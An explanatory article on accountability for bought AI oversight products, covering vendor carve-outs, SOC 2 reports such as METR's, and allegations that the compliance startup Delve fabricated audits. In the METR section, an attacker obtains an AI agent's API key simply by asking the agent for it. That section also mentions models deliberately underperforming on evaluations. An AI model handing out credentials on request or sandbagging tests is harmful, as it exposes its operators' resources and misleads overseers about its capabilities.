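# Who answers for AI oversight bought as a product: vendor carve-outs and customer attestations

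## The parties, the products and four questions to ask of each case

AI oversight products are goods and services that a company buys to check, restrain or document the AI systems it uses. They include audits, certificates, monitoring software and platforms that gather evidence for auditors. The seller usually states in writing which systems, risks and uses its product covers, and the buyer usually signs a statement that its AI complies with the rules. When something goes wrong, responsibility may lie with the buyer, the seller, the company that built the AI, several of them, or none.

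Suppose a bank licenses a résumé-screening model from one firm to score job applicants. It also buys a bias monitor from a second firm to compare the scores of different groups and send an alert when they diverge. Both products run on a third firm's servers. The bank then tells its customers and regulators that its hiring AI is under oversight. Some months later, the software rejects a well-qualified 58-year-old applicant, who suspects her age was the reason. Four companies were involved in that rejection, and each has a contract that defines its own role narrowly.

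### Who takes part and what they sell

The firm that built the screening model is the developer (EU law calls it the provider). The bank is the deployer, because it uses the model in its own operations. The firm that sells the monitor is an oversight vendor: it sells auditing, testing, monitoring, guardrails or compliance software for other firms' AI systems. An outside examiner, often an accountant or a testing laboratory, inspects one of these parties and signs a report on it. The rejected applicant is the affected person. She has no contract with any of the sellers and probably does not know their names.

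Power and knowledge do not line up across these parties. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research and regulation on AI hiring tools and listed what each party controls and what it lacks. Fitted to the bank, their findings look like this:

| Party | In the example | Controls | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
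| Developer | Seller of the screening model | Design of the algorithm | A view of how the model performs at each customer |
| Deployer | The bank | Choice of vendor, settings | Access to the vendor's algorithm, technical expertise |
| Oversight vendor or outside examiner | Seller of the monitor, or an auditor | Independent evaluation | Full access to proprietary systems and training data |
| Affected person | The rejected applicant | Complaints, challenges to the decision | The scoring method and the filtering criteria |
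| Regulator | The authority the bank reports to | Enforcement | Technical depth, reach across jurisdictions |

The products differ in what they can prove. An audit report records what an examiner found when testing a system or reviewing a company's procedures, either on one date or over a set period. A certificate is shorter and declares that a company or product meets a published standard. Monitoring software runs alongside an AI system, logs its outputs and raises alerts, while guardrail software also blocks or rewrites inputs and outputs that break a rule. Evidence-collecting platforms gather logs, settings and policy documents from a company's computers and sort them under the requirements an auditor will later check. An oversight vendor may also need someone to vouch for its own security, such as through a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant reports on a service firm's controls.

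The older market for privacy software shows most clearly why companies buy such products. The law professor Ari Waldman interviewed vendors, sat through product demonstrations and surveyed privacy staff around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. He reported in ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection* that a trade association counted 51 vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later. Companies bought these tools because the law was new and in places unclear, the fines were frightening, and a tool often cost less than a team of engineers. Almost 72 percent of the vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, though most of those products addressed at most two or three of the regulation's many requirements. One company with 13 employees, none of them a lawyer, advertised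 that its technology made it easy to comply with "any data-related legislation".

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, concluded more broadly that audits, trainings and paper trails had come to replace the protection they were supposed to demonstrate. His figures don't measure how often today's AI oversight vendors overclaim, but the bank is in much the same position as the privacy officers he studied. It needs evidence of oversight, and it may lack the skill to judge what it has bought.

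### Attestations, carve-outs and liability

The bank gives its regulators an attestation, which is a signed statement that a firm or system meets stated requirements. Either the responsible firm or an outside examiner can sign one.

A carve-out is a written exclusion of a system, risk, use or party from what a report, contract or law covers. The monitor's contract might cover sex and race but exclude age, and might add that its alerts are not legal advice. The bank's claim that its hiring AI is under oversight would then be accurate for sex and race but not for age, so it would be no help to the 58-year-old applicant. The exclusion need not be in bad faith, since a seller can hardly price an unlimited promise, and a clear exclusion at least warns the buyer. The problem arises when the bank issues its attestation without mentioning the exclusion.

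An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses. If the developer has indemnified the bank, the bank still owes the applicant whatever a court awards her. It can then recover that money from the developer, up to the cap in the contract and only as far as the developer is able to pay. The indemnity normally gives the applicant no claim of her own.

When several firms are at fault, courts need a rule for dividing the damages among them. Say a court awards the applicant $100,000 and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the bank, 30 percent to the developer and 20 percent to the monitor's seller. Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share, so if the developer has gone bankrupt, she collects $70,000. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the whole $100,000 from any one of them, in practice the bank, which must then try to recover the rest from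 the others. The rule therefore determines who bears the risk that a defendant can't pay or can't be reached. Colorado's AI law is one of those that address how fault is divided.

### Many hands, and how little each can see

The applicant's difficulty is an old one in political theory. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He objected both to blaming the person at the top and to blaming everyone collectively. He preferred to judge individuals by what they caused and what they could have done differently.

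His later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), rebuts the excuses that arise when many hands are involved, and two of them fit the bank's suppliers rather well. One is that if this firm had not sold the model, a competitor would have. Thompson replies that this excuse would clear every competitor too, leaving nobody responsible for something that somebody plainly did. The other is ignorance. He holds that an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake to be responsible; it is enough that mistakes of that kind were probable. By that test, if the bank pleads surprise, its purchase of a bias monitor counts against it, because it bought the monitor expecting that scores might be biased.

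The many hands Thompson described mostly belong to people inside organisations. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updated it for machine learning. In software, the hands multiply at four levels: no one person inside a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams and outside suppliers write different modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail. Machine learning adds another layer, because a developer often starts from a model that another company has already trained, itself the product of many hands. Nissenbaum named three more barriers to accountability: treating errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and what she called ownership without liability, where the seller keeps firm property rights in its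 software but disclaims responsibility for what the software does.

A company also often cannot see the whole supply chain it belongs to. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the point beyond which it cannot see the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but it often knows nothing about companies further along the chain. The bank knows the developer and may know that the developer rents servers, but it may have no idea whose base model or labelled data the system depends on. The developer cannot foresee every use its customers will make of the model. Assessing a risk requires knowing how a system was made and where it operates, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no one in the chain knows enough about both.

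Contracts tend to make this worse. Large providers depend little on any single customer, so they can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms that disclaim liability while reserving the right to change or withdraw the service. Commercial secrecy also contributes, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives it as the likely reason why knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers and never reaches the company that has to answer to the regulator. Other risks arise only when the parts run together, so every supplier may believe that it complies. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé parser that shows no bias in isolation but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score.

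Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all parties cooperated fully, no single one could see enough to audit the assembled system. That seems too strong, since they reviewed literature and law but did not test a working system. With full cooperation, an examiner could run matched résumés through the whole chain and see which ones get through. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through pre-trained components as a technical challenge that people can address. If they are right, much of what the parties cannot see is hidden by contracts and trade secrets, which a buyer or a legislature can change.

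Buying a monitor adds another party, the programmer who decided what the law means. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger made this argument about banks' risk-management software in "Technologies of Compliance", written after the 2008 financial crisis. As Caroline Bradley summarised it in a 2009 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, programmers who build compliance systems have to interpret the law to code it, and they turn broad principles into fixed rules. Managers may not fully understand the choices embedded in the software, which are made by "private third-parties invisible to regulators".

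The bank's monitor shows how that happens. US employment guidelines treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, and a programmer can turn that ratio into an alert in an afternoon. But the absence of an alert does not show whether the bank turned down this particular applicant because of her age.

### The case for dividing the work

The bank may have had good reason not to build everything itself. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations through more than 13,000 public documents, and they explain that the network exists because specialisation improves efficiency. A firm that does one thing for many customers learns things about it that a bank's personnel department never will. Waldman also grants that outside experts can do work that a young company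 cannot do in-house. Work can be divided without losing track of who is responsible for it. Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is, as he notes with some irony, to add more of them, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". He wants particular people to have the job of monitoring how an organisation is structured and proposing changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect it.

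But Cen and colleagues also write that liability becomes fragmented when many organisations build a system together. Their map is most detailed around large model developers and leaves out private deals, so it is of limited help in tracing what one bank bought from two small suppliers.

Thompson requires his overseers to be independent, above all financially, and to know the organisation well. These conditions are hard to meet together, because knowing an organisation well usually takes closeness to it. The seller of the bank's monitor may know the hiring system well, but the bank pays the seller and can cancel the contract. An examiner with no such tie may get little access.

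The two camps therefore disagree less than it seems. They can both accept that the developer tests the model, the oversight vendor runs the monitor and the hosting company keeps the servers up. The important question is whether someone is also responsible for checking how the parts behave together, and has the access to do it. If the bank takes on that job and negotiates the access, the applicant is no worse off for the specialisation. But if the bank assumes that the monitor covers it, when the monitor's contract promises only a comparison of scores by sex and race, nobody is responsible for the check. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to allocate responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the regulated user's obligations. That would extend responsibility to suppliers, though someone would still have to establish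 what each of them knew.

### Three gaps and four questions

An accountability gap can mean three things, each with a different remedy. In some cases no one has a duty to do a task, and the remedy is to assign it. For example, no law or contract requires anyone to test the bank's assembled system for age bias, so no one has broken a rule by failing to test it.

In other cases someone has the duty but no authority can penalise a breach. A statute might require the developer to hand over its test results but set no fine for refusing, or the developer might operate from a country where the regulator's orders cannot be enforced. Cobbe and colleagues list cross-border enforcement as one of the lasting difficulties of these supply chains, even where a law claims to apply abroad.

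The remaining gap is that a firm can be liable and the injured person still go unpaid, perhaps because the firm is insolvent, or because the law provides for a fine that goes to the state and gives her no right to sue. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer for a harm, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate for it. They favour strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, for a range of harms to which many parties contribute, and would place it on whoever is best positioned to prevent them. The applicant could then be paid even if nobody worked out which component rejected her.

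Four questions show which gap, if any, a given arrangement leaves open.

1. Who attests? In the example the bank does, largely on the strength of documents from its vendors.
2. What falls outside? The monitor's contract leaves out age, and neither vendor has promised to test the two products together.
3. Who faces a penalty if the attestation is false or the duty goes unmet? The bank is the obvious candidate because it made the statement and the hiring decision. Whether a regulator can also reach the developer or the oversight vendor depends on the statute.
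4. Who compensates the injured person? Most likely the bank, if the applicant can prove her case without seeing how the model scored her. An indemnity may later return some of that money to the bank.

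## How a SOC 2 report divides controls between vendor and customer

When the bank asks the seller of its bias monitor for proof that the product is secure, the seller will probably send a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for these reports. A control is any routine or device that prevents or catches a problem, such as a quarterly check of who still has a working password.

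Companies usually show their SOC 2 reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. METR, a non-profit with about 30 staff that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, has published its own on its website. It has good reason to want one, because AI developers give it access to unreleased models. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), each of these models gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", so that staff can discuss it without naming the developer.

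### Who signs what in METR's report

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* is dated 16 December 2025 and describes the organisation's testing platform as of 1 August 2025. METR's management signs an assertion that the description meets the AICPA's criteria and that the controls are suitably designed. Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa, then signs an opinion on the same two points. METR also wrote the description, chose which criteria to apply and identified the risks, so the auditor worked within a scope its client had set.

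The platform runs tests on AI models in isolated environments, stores the results and restricts which researchers can see which models. METR's description includes the programs that run the tests, the databases, the web page for viewing results and the tools for releasing new code. It excludes developer sandboxes, where staff try things out, and all accounts outside the live system. A list of controls follows, arranged under 33 security criteria. It has fewer distinct controls than entries, since a continuous scan for vulnerabilities appears under eight of the criteria.

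The auditor, Insight Assurance, found that METR's controls were designed well enough to meet METR's commitments, provided that METR operated them and its hosting company carried out the controls it was responsible for. The auditor did not test whether either condition was met.

That first condition makes this a Type 1 report. *DOD Financial Management* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, explains the difference between Type 1 and Type 2. It studies SOC 1 reports, which cover financial reporting but come in the same two types. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor assesses the design of controls on a single date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, and publishes the test results. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026), for example, covers the year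 to 28 February 2026 and includes a section on tests of controls. METR's rules require it to review staff access every quarter. For a Type 1 report, the auditor asks whether such a review would be adequate. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also asks for evidence that the reviews took place.

Insight Assurance limits use of its report to METR, organisations that use the platform or do business with METR, prospective ones, their advisers, and regulators who understand the subject. Anyone can download the report, but someone outside this group who relied on it and lost money would probably have trouble holding the auditor liable. A state licensing board could discipline an accountant for a careless opinion, though that would not repay anyone's losses.

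### Security, but not the quality of evaluations

The SOC 2 report covers METR's security and does not endorse its evaluations. Of the five categories in the AICPA's criteria (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), METR chose only security. The commitments it lists are about access, intrusion, vulnerability scans, security incidents, encryption and the disposal of data.

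METR's management writes in the description that the platform produces "comprehensive model capability assessments", but none of the controls checks whether an assessment is right. The closest is a requirement to test software changes before release. Such testing might catch a bug in the scoring, but it would not show that the test tasks were too easy or that a model had deliberately underperformed. An AI developer can use the report to judge how METR looks after information, but will need other evidence to judge its science.

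The report has limits even on security, as two incidents in 2026 show. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker broke into a researcher's personal server on Amazon's cloud, where AI agents were running. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, a password that lets software use a company's models, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used up model credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The server was outside the system that the auditor had examined, but the key belonged to METR.

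In May, other attackers probed METR's public websites. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a query tool through its public viewer for test transcripts. A bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished data from a database that mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. An outside researcher found and reported the bug, and METR believes no attacker used it.

Both incidents happened more than six months after the date the audit covered, and the auditor had warned that controls can become inadequate as conditions change, so neither incident proves the audit wrong. But an AI developer that read the report in January 2026 would have learned nothing from it about what researchers were doing with METR's keys on their own machines.

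### Suppliers left out of the report

METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services. SOC 2 auditors call such a supplier a subservice organisation, meaning that the vendor needs the supplier's controls to keep its own commitments. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, explains two ways to handle these suppliers. Under the inclusive method, the vendor's report includes the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor examines them too. Under the carve-out method, the report describes the supplier's service but leaves out its controls.

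METR used the carve-out method for Amazon. A vendor that does this must list the controls it assumes the supplier will carry out, called complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs). METR lists only two, that Amazon guards its data centres and that it destroys discarded hardware. The list is short given how much METR rents, because Amazon also supplies METR's databases, its permissions system and a managed version of Kubernetes, the software that starts and restarts METR's test programs. If a fault at Amazon let one customer read another's database, METR's data could leak even if Amazon had carried out both controls.

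The report does not list the companies whose models METR tests as subservice organisations. OpenAI appears in a table of software as an "AI tool", alongside the device manager and the office chat program. Leaving these companies out is defensible for METR, which promised only to keep its platform secure. The omission would matter far more for an oversight vendor whose product relies on another company's model for its verdicts.

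Carve-outs are defensible. The vendor discloses them, and in METR's case the auditor repeats the exclusion on the first page of its report. The supplier usually has its own SOC 2 report, and METR's management reviews Amazon's every year. Having each customer's auditor inspect the same data centres again would waste a lot of money. GAO counted 27 examinations in the US Defense Department in one year, covering eight service organisations and about 85 customers. Without those examinations, customers and their auditors would have had to gather much of the same evidence themselves.

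The defence holds for data centres, whose security matters to every customer in much the same way. For anything more specific, somebody has to compare the vendor's assumptions with what the supplier's auditor tested. The supplier's report must also be reliable. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants warn that the rush for quick, cheap reports may compromise quality and objectivity, which could cause SOC reports to lose their credibility.

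### Controls left to the customer

Vendors can also assume that their customers will operate certain controls, called complementary user entity controls (CUECs), which are necessary for the vendor to meet its commitments. METR lists no CUECs and states that it needs none.

According to the AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors, as quoted in *Complementary User Entity Controls in SOC 2 Reports*, a vendor can usually do without CUECs because it limits its commitments to what it is responsible for and can reasonably perform. The article concludes that CUECs should be fairly uncommon.

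A SOC 2 report without CUECs may come from a vendor that does everything itself, or from one that has promised less. Suppose an employee leaves the bank but can still log in to the bias monitor. If the vendor has promised to keep unauthorised people out, it depends on the bank to report departures, and its report should list that as a CUEC. If the vendor has promised only to admit the people on the bank's list, it can keep that promise without the bank's help, so the report needs no CUEC for this, even though the former employee can still get in.

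CUECs seem to be common in practice. The accounting firm Crowe gives managing user access and securing devices as typical examples for customers of cloud providers (*What Are CUECs in SOC Reports and Why Do They Matter?*, 2025). Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, writes that CUECs appear most often in SOC 2 reports. It also complains that some vendors pad the list with routine duties that any account holder has, which may explain part of the disagreement with the AICPA. *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, warns that contracts set out the customer's general responsibilities but do not always mention the CUECs. A bank that reads the contract but not the report could miss them.

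Auditors also miss complementary user entity controls (CUECs), the controls that a SOC report requires of the customer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of US public companies. Its staff's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) describes audits of companies that had outsourced the processing of their revenue, in which the auditors relied on controls over the resulting data without testing the CUECs. According to Fieldguide, inspectors keep finding three mistakes: auditors test a control that doesn't address the CUEC, never check whether the customer put the control in place, or find a gap and leave it out of their conclusion. The PCAOB's *Annual Report on the Interim Inspection Program* (2025) shows that some brokers' auditors still did not test information from outside service firms in 2024, though the relevant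 findings do not single out CUECs.

Defense Department officials told GAO that auditors sometimes cannot rely on a SOC 1 report, even one with a clean opinion, mainly because customers have not put the required controls in place. In December 2024, only 43 percent of the department's customers had a process for monitoring their service organisations.

These findings come from financial audits, so they don't give a failure rate for SOC 2 reports on AI products. But a financial audit brings in a second auditor, whose work an inspector may later check. A SOC 2 report on an AI monitor may go no further than the bank's purchasing department, where CUECs are unlikely to be handled better.

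### Ten controls and one leaked email

Suppose the bank now lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, write to job applicants, and buys a guardrail that reads every outgoing email and blocks any that contains another applicant's personal data. The guardrail's seller has no AI model of its own, so it sends each email to a model company for a verdict. It runs its software on a cloud host's servers. Its SOC 2 report carves out both suppliers. The agent then sends an applicant an email containing someone else's medical history, and the guardrail fails to block it.

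The table lists ten controls that the bank needs to prevent this. It covers the case where the seller, the cloud host and the model company each have a clean Type 2 report that is limited to security and includes ordinary controls like those on METR's list.

| | Control | Who would operate it | Whose report tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only authorised staff can change the blocking rules | Guardrail seller | Seller's |
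| 2 | Staff test and approve every software update | Guardrail seller | Seller's |
| 3 | An alert goes out if the guardrail stops running | Guardrail seller | Seller's |
| 4 | Locks and guards keep intruders away from the servers | Cloud host | Host's |
| 5 | Shared machines keep customers' programs and data apart | Cloud host | Host's |
| 6 | Only authorised staff can alter the live model | Model company | Model company's |
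| 7 | The seller gets a warning before the model changes | Model company | Nobody's |
| 8 | Every email from the agent passes through the guardrail | Bank | Nobody's |
| 9 | The guardrail holds an email back if the model doesn't answer | Guardrail seller | Nobody's |
| 10 | Someone measures how many leaks the guardrail misses | Unassigned | Nobody's |

Four of the ten controls go untested, for different reasons. The seller's report lists the warning about model changes as a CSOC, so the seller's auditor assumes it is in place. The model company's auditor doesn't test it either, because the model company promised its customers security but not notice of changes. Both reports are accurate, but the seller's report relies on a control that the model company's report doesn't cover. If the model company replaced its model on Monday night and the new one is worse at spotting medical details, control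 2 doesn't help, because the seller itself changed nothing.

Routing every email through the guardrail is a complementary user entity control (CUEC), which the seller's report assigns to the bank. Only the bank can check that every email goes through the guardrail. Someone in the personnel department could, for example, have connected the agent to a second mailbox that bypasses it.

Control 9 is missing from the seller's report because the seller never wrote it down as a control, and no security criterion mentions it by name. Faults of this kind are easy to overlook. The app on the METR researcher's server had such a fault. It failed "open", silently switching off its login check and leaving the system exposed to the internet for days.

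Nobody has taken responsibility for measuring how many leaks the product misses. The seller may have measured this on its own test emails, but its auditor had no reason to look at the result, and the bank may have assumed that a clean report meant the product worked.

The count depends on which controls are listed, and a careful firm could lower it. If the seller added control 9 to its report and the bank's internal auditors tested control 8, the count would fall to two. But if all three reports were Type 1, like METR's, no auditor would have tested whether any of the ten controls worked in practice.

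The reports settle very little for the applicant whose medical history leaked. She would most likely bring her claim against the bank, which sent the email. If the bank then tried to recover the money from the seller, the seller could produce its list of CUECs and ask whether the bank had followed it.

### What the criteria ask about AI

The criteria in METR's report date from 2017, before the current generation of AI products. When the AICPA revised its guidance in 2022, it changed the "points of focus", the explanatory notes attached to each criterion, but not the criteria themselves (EY, 2022). An auditor doesn't have to justify using the criteria for a guardrail, because under the accountants' own standards, criteria from a body that the AICPA has designated count as suitable by definition (AICPA, *Trust Services Criteria*, 2020).

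The criteria are general enough to cover an AI product as software, including its keys, servers and updates, but they cover much less of what the model does. Under one criterion, a company should watch for anomalies that may point to malicious acts, natural disasters or errors that affect its objectives. Whether a guardrail's wrong verdict on an email counts as such an error depends on what the seller has promised. It does if the seller has committed to catching 95 percent of leaks, but probably doesn't if the seller has promised only to keep the service secure.

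The criteria fit agents' actions no better. The access criteria require that each user have only the permissions the job requires, and the bank's agent did need permission to send email. Another criterion covers unauthorised or malicious software, but the attacker got the key from METR's agent by typing a request, without installing anything.

Auditors use the existing general criteria. METR protects unreleased models with codenames, separate teams and a proxy server that checks every request to a model. The list that the auditor examined covers measures like these with general statements, such as that access depends on a person's role. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI contract-management software, likewise based its Type 2 report on the AICPA's general criteria for describing a service firm's system.

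A vendor that wants to show more can add the processing integrity category, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. It can also ask the auditor to add criteria from another framework, an arrangement that accounting firms market as "SOC 2+". Or it can write a control of its own, such as a monthly measurement of missed leaks, and have the auditor test it. The auditor could confirm that the vendor took the measurement every month, but the AICPA's criteria set no acceptable miss rate, so the bank would still have to decide whether missing one leak in twenty is good enough.

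The seller might instead offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The standard requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people, and its controls include testing the systems, monitoring them in operation and dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers. An outside certification body checks that the organisation has the required management system and follows it. The body does not certify that a particular guardrail works, and the standard sets no maximum error rate.

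As with SOC 2, the organisation draws the boundary itself, but the certificate gives an outsider much less information. Its scope statement is often only a sentence or two, perhaps "development and operation of the email guardrail service". Such a statement need not mention the model company or anything the bank must do, whereas a SOC 2 report using the carve-out method has to name the supplier's services and list what the vendor expects of the supplier. The organisation must also draw up a "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls and gives reasons for leaving any out, but this is a separate document that the bank may have to ask for. To find out how many leaks the guardrail misses, the bank would need the seller's test results, or it could send a few hundred made-up emails through the guardrail and count the misses.

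## Delve: a compliance platform accused of fabricating audits

A SOC 2 report is useful only if an auditor has examined the evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer accused Delve, an American startup, of arranging reports in which the auditors signed whatever Delve gave them. Delve denies this, and the accusation remains unproven.

Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023 and took it through the startup accelerator Y Combinator. It later raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication. Delve sells a platform that collects evidence for SOC 2 audits and for certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It also offers help with the GDPR and HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

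According to *Delve*, a Substack post by the accuser, DeepDelver (2026), the company first offered SOC 2 for $15,000. It lowered the price to $13,000 during the sales call and to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a staged attack on the customer's own systems) included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, it would have paid them only $30 an hour. DeepDelver writes that the test never took place, because Delve advised that an automated scan would be enough.

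### What the leaked drafts contain

In late December 2025 an unknown sender told several hundred Delve customers that a Google spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports was open to the public. Kaushik emailed customers a few days later. In DeepDelver's copy of the email, he blamed human error, confirmed that the spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports and assured them that their reports were valid. Both sides agree that the drafts leaked, so the dispute is over what they prove.

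DeepDelver published the accusation on 19 March 2026, after comparing notes with people at other Delve customers. It counted 493 of 494 SOC 2 files that contained the same sentence about security software on laptops. The most widely repeated version of this figure, that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, overstates the finding. The shared sentence belongs to the system description, which compliance platforms often help their customers write. Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to a newsletter from the business magazine Inc., and that explanation is adequate for this figure.

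It works less well for the auditor's part of the drafts. The leak included 259 draft Type 2 reports, the kind with test results. All 259 stated that the company had had no security incidents, lost no customers and made no significant changes to key roles, so the auditor couldn't test the related controls. The sentence about incidents was missing the same verb in every draft. In each draft, the response to a control about cyber insurance was a remark about cyber incidents. Some customers had not yet described their company, but their drafts already contained test results and a favourable conclusion.

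Auditors word their opinions in much the same way across the profession, so matching opinions are weak evidence of fabrication. Test results should differ, because they record what an auditor found at a particular company. One customer had replaced the stock description with a detailed account of its own systems, but its draft still had the same controls and results as the rest. Another draft had Accorian's cover but the licence number of a different audit firm, Accorp.

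Delve maintains that its templates are only starting points, and a draft can change before an auditor signs it. DeepDelver compared one customer's draft with the version the customer later published and found that only an electronic signature had been added, and reports the same for other customers. The matching text doesn't rule out that an auditor tested everything and left the wording alone, although that would require a great many companies to have lost no customers during their audit periods.

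DeepDelver also accuses Delve of inventing evidence. The platform offered ready-made board minutes, three imaginary security incidents with suggested responses, and a list of ten default risks. Template minutes are harmless unless a company dates and submits them for a meeting it never held, as DeepDelver's own employer did. A more serious accusation is that Delve itself marked security training, background checks and laptop checks as complete for employees who had done none of them. The use of templates would not explain those records, but the public evidence for this accusation is mainly DeepDelver's account of one customer's records.

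### Who promised what

Delve promised speed and, according to DeepDelver, told customers that it used the best US audit firms and had never failed an audit. In its defence, Delve says it only prepares the evidence. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that does not issue compliance reports. In a later post, quoted by the Indian publication Infinity Compliance, Delve added, "We have never signed an audit report." Even if that is true, it does not answer DeepDelver's main accusation, which is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions.

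On 3 April the founders went further in a video, calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor rather than a whistleblower, MIT's student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported. According to Infinity Compliance, Kaushik wrote that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and taken internal data. He described the posts as a mixture of fabricated claims and stolen data taken out of context, conceding that some of the material is genuine.

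Delve also dropped audit firms that it considered substandard, offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, and said it had halted all automation that touched audit work. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university. None of this amounts to admitting fraud, but it makes it harder for Delve to leave the blame with the auditors, since Delve had introduced customers to those firms.

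Y Combinator and Delve have ended their relationship. Inc. reported that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, three of Delve's better-known customers, were moving to rival platforms. TechCrunch's *The reputation of troubled YC startup Delve has gotten even worse* (2026) reported a further accusation that Delve had passed off another company's open-source software as its own. Delve replied that the licence allowed commercial use and that it had rebuilt much of the code.

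The most important assurance came from the audit firms. An auditor that signs a SOC 2 opinion states that it examined the evidence under the AICPA's standards, while the customer's management remains responsible for the system description and the controls. DeepDelver estimates that, in the six months before its post, more than 99 percent of Delve's customers used Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001. It alleges that both firms operate from India and keep only nominal American addresses. Whether the audit work was done at all, and whether a licensed accountant supervised it, matters far more than the addresses that much of the post discusses, since operating from India breaks no rule.

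Delve's customers signed the management assertions. According to DeepDelver, the assertions in Accorp's Type 2 reports listed all five of the AICPA's categories, although the tests covered only security. A customer could have noticed the mismatch by reading its own report. METR, by contrast, claimed only the one category its auditor examined.

Even DeepDelver's account leaves it unclear how far customers were victims. DeepDelver argues that they made their statements in good faith, but admits that the writer's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. The company also said nothing when Delve's software repeated the same claims in answers to a prospective client. Other customers may have believed the claims. A court would have to distinguish between these customers, which could decide who can recover money from Delve and who is a defendant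 alongside it.

In the meantime, customers carry much of the risk. The security research firm IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that liability for flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them. The accounting firm KPMG says that auditors are responsible for their own independence, but if they fail to keep it, the audited company is left with a report nobody trusts. Companies that handle personal data also remain bound by the GDPR if their certificates turn out to be flawed.

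The buyers who accepted these reports had promised Delve nothing, though many had told their own customers that they vet their suppliers. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies never opened the report. Follow-up questions did work, however. When other buyers asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send.

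Reading one report alone might not have revealed the alleged fabrication. If the seller of the bank's bias monitor had sent the bank one of these reports, the bank would have seen a single plausible document. The repetition shows only when someone compares several companies' reports. Confidentiality agreements usually prevent that, and in this case a leak made the comparison possible.

### LiteLLM, Mercor and the lawsuits

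Eight days after the post appeared, attackers planted a password-stealing backdoor in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library for connecting software to AI models. The infected versions were online for about 40 minutes. One victim was Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Mercor had confirmed a major breach (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor was not a Delve customer, but LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve and displayed both.

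Contractors whose data Mercor held began suing within a day. ComplianceHub, a compliance news site, examined four class actions filed in early April 2026 and noted press reports of a fifth. Three of the four named only Mercor. The fourth, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, in a federal court in Texas, also named Delve and the company behind LiteLLM. The complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated reports. That looks like an overcount, because 494 is DeepDelver's total for the SOC 2 files in the leak, and the leak included unfinished drafts and test files with random typing in place of a company name. As of ComplianceHub's article, no court had found any defendant liable.

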